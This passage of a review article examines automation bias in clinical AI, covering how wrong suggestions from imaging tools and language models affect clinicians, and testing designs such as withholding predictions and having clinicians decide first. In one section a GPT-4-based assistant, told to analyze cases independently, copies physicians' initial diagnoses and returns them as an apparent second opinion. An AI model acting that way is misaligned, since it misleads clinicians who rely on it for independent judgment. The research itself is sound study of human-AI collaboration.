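The physicians diagnosed the eight chest X-ray cases from the labelling experiment by Gaube and colleagues. They looked at each X-ray first and then saw a suggested diagnosis, supposedly from an AI tool. One group also saw a box on the X-ray marking the abnormality that had led to the suggestion. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own, with text saying that the tool had found the two similar. The researchers gave each physician wrong suggestions for two randomly chosen cases, so every X-ray appeared with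 correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others.

| Explanation | Correct diagnoses with correct advice | Correct diagnoses with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Comparison image | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians did significantly better with the box than with the comparison image when the advice was correct (p < 0.001), but the difference was not significant when it was wrong (p = 0.39). The published standard errors of about one point make the figures for wrong advice look more precise than they are. The researchers appear to have calculated them using all 1,735 answers, although only 191 answers with one type of explanation and 238 with the other involved wrong advice. A rough recalculation suggests that, with wrong advice, accuracy could have been anywhere from 11 points lower to 6 points higher with the box than with the comparison image.

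The choice between the two depends on how often the tool is right. If p is the share of correct advice, the box gains 7.5p points and loses 2.5(1 − p), so it is better whenever p is above 25%. Even at the unfavorable end of the interval, it would be better if the tool were right more than about 59% of the time.

The researchers also measured how quickly physicians accepted or rejected a suggestion. Those who saw a box tended to accept advice faster, whether right or wrong. The box may therefore have worked partly by making physicians check less, which saves time and raises accuracy only when the advice is good. Physicians did not rate the advice as significantly more useful with one explanation than with the other, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed this effect.

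The experiment had no group without an explanation and no unaided baseline, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none. The harm from wrong advice depended heavily on the error. When the tool suggested venous congestion for a patient with pneumonia, 24 of 45 physicians still gave the right diagnosis. When it suggested a lung nodule for a patient with a broken rib, only 8 of 58 did. The fracture was hard to find in any case, since only 54% of physicians named it even when the advice was correct. A study using eight errors like the second would report much greater average harm than one using eight like the first.

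#### Evidence that explanations help

Two other studies compared AI advice with and without an explanation but did not single out wrong advice. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy images, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without them (95% interval for the gain 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The averages imply false alarms on about 23% of healthy images with explanations and 32% without them.

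*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes the second study. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with a map of the image areas behind each prediction as well. The gain from adding the map was not significant. Most of the help came from the prediction, as it did for the intensive care doctors whose doses barely changed when Nagendran and colleagues added an explanation.

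An explanation may help more with false alarms than with other errors. A radiologist can check a harmless shadow that the software has marked and dismiss it, but if the software misses a tumor, there is no marked area to check.

### When the software misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes an experiment with ten experienced readers from England's breast screening program. The full results appeared in July 2026. The readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers selected the cases to include many errors the tool had actually made, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms on normal cases.

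AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for the 14 cancers the tool had missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Unlike the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this one had a baseline, so it measured the loss directly.

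False alarms had the opposite effect. With the AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal cases it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it, even though it had placed three marks on the images.

Both results mean that readers recalled fewer women with AI. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. The eye-tracking data count against this as the whole explanation. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that readers' visual search changed only when the tool was wrong. If readers had just become more reluctant to recall women, their search might also have changed when the tool was right.

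The researchers attribute the missed cancers to less thorough searching. But the readers' gaze changed only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second, while they missed nearly half of the cancers they had found on their own. Some readers may have looked at the tumor, felt unsure and dismissed it because it was not marked. They would need a different remedy, because searching the whole image would not help someone who had already seen the tumor.

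The same shift in attention helps when the marks are right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately overall. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Sánchez also reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which suggests that AI-supported reading found more cancers without missing more. Readers may still have missed some tumors because the software had not marked them, but the trial's totals can't show how many.

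### How far experience protects

Experience protected readers most clearly in a small study of false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in arteries), with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery's shape.

| Readers | Rated as unremarkable without AI | Rated as unremarkable with a false alarm |
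|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, but the pattern matches part of what Dratsch and colleagues found. When the supposed AI suggested too high a BI-RADS grade, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, moderately experienced radiologists scored 2.4, and very experienced radiologists scored 1.2. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable to automation bias.

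Experience seems to help less when the AI misses a finding. The ten screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. An experienced reader may recognize a harmless blood vessel from memory when the AI marks it, but a missed cancer has no mark to draw her attention. This explanation is a guess, because no study here tested both kinds of error on readers with different levels of experience.

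Restricting AI to senior staff would not be a simple solution either, since junior readers also stand to gain the most from correct suggestions. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of X-rays for collapsed lungs, cites earlier research for this point. In the study's own data, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI, so experienced doctors can gain a lot too.

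### The errors of a more accurate model

Most of these experiments used far more wrong suggestions than a good tool would produce. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a model whose errors all occurred naturally. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 2.3%.

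| Outcome when the prediction was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Pathologist gave the correct diagnosis | 26 |
| Pathologist matched the wrong prediction, but was right without AI | 12 |
| Pathologist matched the wrong prediction, and was also wrong without AI | 81 |
| Pathologist gave a different wrong diagnosis | 1 |

The pathologists' diagnoses matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 readings, or 77.5%. All 93 would count as overreliance under the older measure of reliance, which ignores the unaided decision, but only 12 would under the newer one.

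The table also puts an upper limit on the harm from the wrong predictions. The pathologists were right in 26 of these 120 readings with AI, and in at least 12 and at most 39 without it. The net loss was therefore at most 13 correct readings, about 11% of the 120 and 0.25% of all readings. If they were right in fewer than 26 without AI, they did better with the wrong predictions. Across the whole trial, 477 readings were wrong without AI and right with it.

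Even so, the pathologists abandoned at least 12 of at most 39 correct diagnoses, or 31%, when given bad advice. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since people sometimes diagnose the same slide differently on two occasions even without AI. In a Milan mammography study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

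The harm was small mainly because the model was rarely wrong and tended to fail on cases that the pathologists also got wrong. Errors on such cases lower the break-even accuracy. Researchers who insert errors at random, or choose errors that a careful clinician should catch, will measure a larger loss for each error.

A model's errors may not remain limited to hard cases. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on the eye-tracking study, warns in Hall's article that an update to the AI or the mammography machine could change the tool's performance, and that experienced radiologists might not notice because they are used to it working well. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients.

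## Interfaces that withhold or delay the recommendation

Wrong advice should do less harm if the clinician never sees it, or sees it only after forming a view of the case. In selective prediction, the system shows no recommendation when the model's confidence is low. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice, for instance by having them decide first, wait, or ask for it. Both methods go further than the lists of options in the sepsis experiment, which softened the advice but still showed it immediately. Neither method requires a better model, but both can reduce how much clinicians benefit from correct advice.

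### Withholding predictions

Developers usually evaluate selective prediction on old cases that clinicians and the model have judged separately. They replace the model's doubtful answers with the clinicians' and count the remaining errors. This assumes that clinicians who know the tool has withheld an answer will decide just as they would without a tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states, tested this assumption. Several of its researchers had earlier tested heatmaps with biased X-ray models.

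As in the heatmap experiment, the patients had acute respiratory failure and could have any combination of three conditions. Each vignette therefore required separate decisions about whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, a diuretic for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The vignettes described 45 real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the diagnoses.

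Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The tool scored each condition from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely). The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the tool replaced some scores with a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that the message was not an opinion about the condition and that they should assess the condition themselves.

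The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores, and the model was right on only about 10% of those 28. This was close to a best case for selective prediction, because a real tool would not know the diagnoses and would have to withhold many more correct predictions to catch as many wrong ones.

The table covers only the conditions behind those 28 scores. It reports unneeded treatments as a share of patients without the condition and missed treatments (false negatives) as a share of patients with it.

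| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the baseline, but clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without AI. This could be a bad trade-off, because the researchers note that undertreating acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it. On the other 107 scores, where the model was mostly right, clinicians' accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when they saw every score, and 83% with selective prediction.

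The evidence for an overall benefit is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Accuracy was significantly below the baseline when predictions were wrong but not when they were withheld. The paper does not directly test the five-point difference between these two conditions.

The results for diagnosis, the main outcome the researchers had named in advance, are more favorable to withholding predictions. Clinicians' diagnoses were 63% accurate without AI, 62% when the tool withheld its prediction and 53% when it gave a wrong one. Clinicians missed more conditions when the tool withheld its prediction than they did without AI (46% vs. 39%), but the difference was not significant. The increase in missed conditions is therefore well supported only for treatment decisions.

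### How clinicians interpret a missing prediction

The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition. The diagnoses fit this explanation, since clinicians seem to have become less willing to diagnose the condition in anyone when the tool withheld a score. They missed it more often in patients who had it, and they diagnosed it less often in patients who did not (21%, compared with 28% without AI).

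The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. If a breathless patient has a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind easily and seems to explain the symptoms. The clinician may then stop looking for a second cause.

Confirming what the message meant did not stop clinicians from missing more treatments when the tool withheld its prediction. The rate of missed treatments rose 13 percentage points from baseline among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, and 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools might teach clinicians how to interpret a missing score. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance.

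A missing score is informative, but it often means the opposite of what these clinicians seem to have inferred. In an invented example, 30 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and the tool shows no score for 9 of them and for 7 of the other 70. Of the 16 patients without a score, 9 (56%) have pneumonia, compared with 30% of all patients. This pattern is likely whenever most patients do not have the condition, because a model's prediction is least certain when the predicted risk is near 50%, which is then above the average risk. A clinician reassured by a missing score would undertreat a high-risk group.

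The meaning of a missing label also depends on what the tool could have shown instead. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied German radiologists using software that tags a mammogram as "normal" when the model's confidence is high. About 39% of the mammograms in the AI group received neither this tag nor a warning. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither label. The missing tag gave them a reason to look harder, but the unlabeled images were probably also more difficult.

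Simulations cannot reveal reactions like these, because their programmers have to specify how clinicians will behave. In *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), a confirmation step raised simulated psychologists' acceptance of AI diagnoses by 23%. However, one of the program's rules turned some unlikely rejections into acceptances, so the result is weak evidence of how real psychologists would respond.

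### Setting the confidence threshold

A real tool needs a confidence threshold below which it shows nothing. In a hypothetical example, a tool predicts whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, and 40 of them do.

| Model's confidence | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Pneumonias the model misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 50 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 to 89% | 30 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
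| Below 70% | 20 | 10 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that clinicians follow every prediction they see. When the tool shows no prediction, they miss 40% of pneumonia cases and treat 20% of patients without pneumonia.

| Setting | Wrong predictions withheld | Correct predictions withheld | Missed pneumonias | Unneeded treatments | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
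| Withhold below 70% | 8 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Withhold below 90% | 14 | 36 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Withhold everything | 16 | 84 | 16 | 12 | 28 |

A threshold of 70% withholds the model's predictions for 20 patients. Although 12 of those predictions are correct, the threshold avoids two errors overall because clinicians deciding for themselves are right about 14 of the patients. Raising the threshold to 90% withholds predictions for another 30 patients. The model is right about 24 of them and the clinicians about 22, so the total number of errors goes back up by two.

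Even the better threshold, 70%, leads to one more missed pneumonia than showing every prediction. If one missed pneumonia is as bad as m unneeded treatments, the total harm, measured in unneeded treatments, is 6m + 10 when every prediction is shown and 7m + 7 when predictions below 70% are withheld. Withholding is better only if m is less than 3. If clinicians did not find a missing prediction reassuring and missed 30% of pneumonias instead of 40%, the 70% threshold would leave 6 missed pneumonias and 7 unneeded treatments, which would be better than showing every prediction for any value of m.

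The break-even formula can be adapted to this choice. Let S be clinicians' accuracy when the tool shows nothing, and let C and W again be their accuracy with correct and wrong advice. If a prediction has a probability q of being correct, withholding it helps when

q < (S − W) / (C − W).

In the experiment with 259 clinicians, treatment decisions were 55% accurate when the tool withheld its prediction and 50% accurate when it showed a wrong one. Correct predictions raised accuracy by about 5 points on other cases. If the gain were the same here, accuracy with a correct prediction would be about 67%, up from a baseline of 62%. The tool should then withhold a prediction only if its chance of being correct is below (55 − 50)/(67 − 50), or 29%. A well-calibrated model's yes-or-no predictions are always at least 50% likely to be correct, so a tool using one should withhold nothing. If clinicians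 had stayed at their 62% baseline when the tool showed nothing, the threshold would have been (62 − 50)/(67 − 50), or 71%.

The same calculation for diagnosis gives a threshold of about 56%. These results come from small differences between published averages, so a hospital cannot use them to set its own threshold. But they show that the right threshold depends on how clinicians react to a missing prediction, which a test on old records cannot measure.

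### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions, but identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

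The researchers compared three forcing designs with advice that appeared immediately. In the first, participants chose an answer and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

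| Design | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right ingredient over all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but participants still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. Overall accuracy barely changed, so participants must have benefited less from correct advice. Judging from the averages, participants given correct advice found the right ingredient about 67% of the time under cognitive forcing and 72% when the advice appeared immediately.

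The reduction was clear only for this first step. For the whole decision, including the replacement, participants followed wrong advice 26% of the time with cognitive forcing and 30% without it, not a significant difference. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting or asking for the recommendation.

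The paper's abstract states that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. But their ratings of trust and of how much they would like to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences were not significant. The claim is based mainly on correlations showing that participants who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. People who trust an AI are likely to follow its mistakes under any design, so these correlations do not show that a design must be unpleasant to reduce overreliance.

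### Whether clinicians should decide first

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is the form of cognitive forcing that researchers have tested most directly with clinicians. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's output with the image, and the other saw it after making a provisional diagnosis. The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They rarely changed their minds after seeing its output.

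Agreeing less with both correct and wrong advice helps only when a tool is below its break-even accuracy, and the same is true of general distrust of AI. In the veterinary study, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but showing its output immediately improved their diagnoses only marginally because they also accepted more of its errors.

A larger trial with physicians found no advantage in deciding first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group of 27 could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as medical websites, then gave the AI both the case and their answers. The AI was supposed to analyze the case independently before comparing its conclusions with theirs. Physicians who did not know which group an answer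 came from graded it on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI's advice | 75% |
| Physicians who decided first, after the AI's advice | 82% |
| Physicians who used the AI from the start | 85% |

The difference between the two orders was not significant (3.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9% higher than those who decided first (p = 0.026). Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the physicians who decided first revised their answers, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

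The AI scored 87% or 90% without a physician (the paper gives both figures), so following it more closely would usually have helped. Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for correct and wrong advice, so deciding first may have protected physicians from some errors while making them less likely to accept good suggestions. The trial cannot show which order would be better with a less accurate tool.

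#### When the AI copies the clinician

Deciding first also changed the AI's advice in this trial. In a sample of 58 cases, when the AI had received the physician's three initial diagnoses, its list included all of them 48% of the time. When physicians used the AI from the start, its list included all three diagnoses from an unaided initial set only 3% of the time. The AI had been instructed to work independently but still copied, so some physicians received their own ideas back in what looked like a second opinion.

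In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of language models. When the clinician's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o, an older model, listed it 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. When the notes contained the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 points more often, partly because they repeated it from the notes.

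To avoid this problem, software could run the model on the case alone, store the answer and reveal it once the clinician has committed to a decision. Everett and colleagues' trial did not test this arrangement, so its result may understate the value of having the clinician decide first.

Clinicians who first make their own judgment can still be influenced by the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, final estimates were on average about halfway between the expert's own assessment and the AI's recommendation. The AI's influence appeared stronger under time pressure.

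Patients may still prefer that their doctor decide first. In the second of two vignette experiments described in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed a judgment before looking at its output. Some said this order made the doctor less likely to depend too much on the AI.

#### A delayed warning in breast screening

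The German screening software applies the same idea in routine work. When the model classifies a mammogram as highly suspicious, the software shows nothing at first. A warning with the suspicious area marked appears only if the radiologist calls the mammogram normal, and the radiologist must then accept or reject the warning.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second radiologist who reads each mammogram might have found some of these cancers anyway. After adjusting for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled about the same share of women in both groups. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would be.

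The "normal" tag, which radiologists see from the start, may have led them to miss some cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group. In the comparison group, where the software made predictions but did not show them, they found 25 among the 107,164 it rated normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, 16 more than they did. This rough calculation doesn't adjust for differences between the groups, and chance could explain much of the gap. But the gap fits the concern that radiologists search less carefully when they are reassured before a reading.

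### The cost in time

Primary care clinicians in the co-design study said they had no time to judge whether to trust each prediction, so a design that interrupts every decision may be hard to introduce. The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested would take up 2.5% of a typical 20-minute US visit and 5% of a ten-minute British one, if the clinician had nothing else to do while waiting.

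Deciding first added fairly little time in the studies that measured it. It did not lengthen the veterinary radiologists' work. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added 57 seconds per case, which was not statistically significant, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Ninety-two seconds is about 8% of a 20-minute visit and 15% of a ten-minute one. The larger problem for primary care is that physicians in both groups took more than ten minutes per case, even without a patient in the room.

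Delaying only the advice that conflicts with the clinician's decision adds much less reading time. In the German study, mammograms that the model classified as highly suspicious took a median of 99 seconds to read, 69 seconds longer than unclassified ones. The highly suspicious mammograms made up only 1.5% of the total, so the extra time averages roughly one second per mammogram.

An antidepressant tool could work the same way, showing nothing unless the clinician chose a drug that conflicted with the patient's record, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease. The warning would have to appear before the clinician and patient settled on the drug, because reopening the choice would take up more of the visit. The tool would catch only conflicts with recorded information, and it would not help a clinician who did not know what to try after an SSRI failed.

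## Language-model assistants that give doctors wrong answers

A doctor can describe a patient to a language model in ordinary sentences, ask for a diagnosis and then dispute the answer. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, explain that such a model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. The model usually gives reasons for its answer, and they can read just as smoothly when the answer is wrong. A confident paragraph doesn't suggest doubt the way a dropout score of 55% does. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

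A language model often has only what the doctor types, whereas the Aifred system used fixed questionnaires and the mammography tools received the whole image. If the doctor leaves out a patient's weight loss, for example, the answer will not take it into account. The advice can also change during the exchange, because each reply depends on everything written so far, including the doctor's own opinions.

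### Doctors with and without a language model

An early trial found little benefit from giving doctors a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians (26 attending physicians and 24 residents) in family, internal and emergency medicine. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so access to the model closed only about an eighth of that gap. Physicians may have dismissed good suggestions, and may also have asked narrow questions and so missed the answer the model could have given to the full case.

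Later trials were more favorable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues also did better after seeing an AI's advice.

The largest gain came from a trial in Pakistan. According to LUMS, a university in Lahore, 58 physicians took part, and those with GPT-4o averaged 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources. The physicians in Pakistan may have had more room to improve than those in the 2024 trial, who scored 74% without GPT-4, but the two trials' scores may not be comparable.

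*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the preprint describing the trial, states that the Pakistani researchers had taught all participants about language models beforehand. The trial therefore shows how much the model helped trained physicians, but not whether untrained physicians would have gained less.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

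The same research group later tested how trained physicians respond to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

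Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. All physicians could also use conventional medical resources. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

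Three physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the recommended diagnostic steps in each answer, without knowing which group the answer came from.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in half of the advice | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

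These averages understate the effect of each error because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If the three altered recommendations caused all of the harm, the reasoning score on those vignettes fell by about 23 points, twice the unadjusted difference of 11.6. If the 30% of physicians who did not consult ChatGPT also lost nothing, the loss among those who read the advice would be about 33 points.

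The trial compared faulty advice with good advice and had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. They scored about 85% with good advice and, by the estimate above, about 62% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 75% unaided, the break-even accuracy would be (75 − 62) / (85 − 62), or about 57%. If they would have scored 60% unaided, even the wrong advice would have done no harm on average, which is possible because a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis may still list useful evidence or a sensible test.

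The trial suggests that 20 hours of training is not enough protection on its own, because trained physicians still followed wrong advice. It does not show that the course failed, because it had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have followed wrong advice more often. The statistical plan, *Trust or Verify* (2025), dates from about three weeks before the trial began, which makes it less likely that the researchers chose their main outcome after seeing the results.

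#### A traffic light for each answer

The researchers later tried adding a warning to the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI, who diagnosed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. The researchers again planted errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

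Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike selective prediction, the traffic light leaves the advice on the screen, so physicians can still use it if they disagree with the warning. The same group saw both the light and the general accuracy figure, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

The planted errors probably made the traffic light look more useful than it would be in a clinic. The researchers had changed ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT gets a hard case wrong, models trained on similar text may get it wrong too, and the light could be green for a wrong answer. A fairer test would use errors that ChatGPT made on its own.

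### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Cusacovich and colleagues tested a diagnostic assistant that made its own errors. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The researchers chose difficult cases from a published collection. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, reasons for them, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. In the other 120, the doctors worked alone. They could not look anything up in either condition.

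At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 75% of the consultations with the assistant and 65% of those without it. After the researchers accounted for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the doctor's first diagnosis alone, the gain was 9.2 points, which was not significant. Consultations with the assistant took 35 seconds longer on average.

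#### The sign of overreliance

The assistant also analyzed the consultations in which doctors could not see its suggestions, so the researchers could count how often a doctor and the assistant independently made the same mistake, which most studies of agreement cannot do. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but its 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, so chance could explain it.

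In the unassisted consultations, doctors agreed with the hidden suggestions often enough that about 21 of the 29 matches would have been expected without the display. The display might be responsible for the other eight or so. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 29 might have looked like overreliance. Doctors and the assistant may have made the same mistakes partly because they had the same information. The assistant's only input was the conversation, so if the doctor never asked about a family history of clots, neither had that information.

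The published counts can also be used to estimate how often the first diagnosis was correct with correct and wrong suggestions. The table assumes that every leading suggestion was either correct or wrong, and that when the suggestion and the doctor's diagnosis were both correct, they matched.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor correct when it was hidden | Doctor correct when it was visible |
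|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% (47 of 73) | 82% (73 of 89) |
| Wrong | 30% (14 of 47) | 12% (6 of 51) |

By this estimate, seeing a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by about the same amount. An assistant that was right about half the time would leave average accuracy unchanged, and this one was right in 64% of the assisted consultations. The estimate uses separate baselines for the cases the assistant got right and wrong, because doctors working alone did much worse on the cases it got wrong. The counts are small, and the estimate is not adjusted for differences between doctors and cases.

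#### How far the benefit might carry over

Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant helped most with the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points, and that it lowered accuracy by 8 points in the easiest quarter. But they counted a case as hard if the unassisted doctors often got it wrong. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, it would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would look better on it even if the assistant had no effect. If the unassisted doctors did well by chance, the case would count as easy, and the assistant would look harmful. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore treat this finding as a hypothesis.

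In a real clinic, doctors can consult a guideline or a colleague, which would probably reduce the assistant's advantage. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations. The doctors rated the assistant 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, but they gave one overall rating, which is weak evidence of whether they noticed its mistakes.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's advice. They randomized 2,069 patients at two hospitals in China, some of whom talked to the chatbot before seeing a specialist. The specialist then received a report with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes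 about patients who had used the chatbot from their notes about patients who had not.

Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a few wrong diagnoses among hundreds of notes would hardly change the overall pattern, and the researchers did not separately test how specialists responded to wrong reports. Patients also supplied the information themselves, so a specialist's first impression could not influence the report.

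### Which written explanations help

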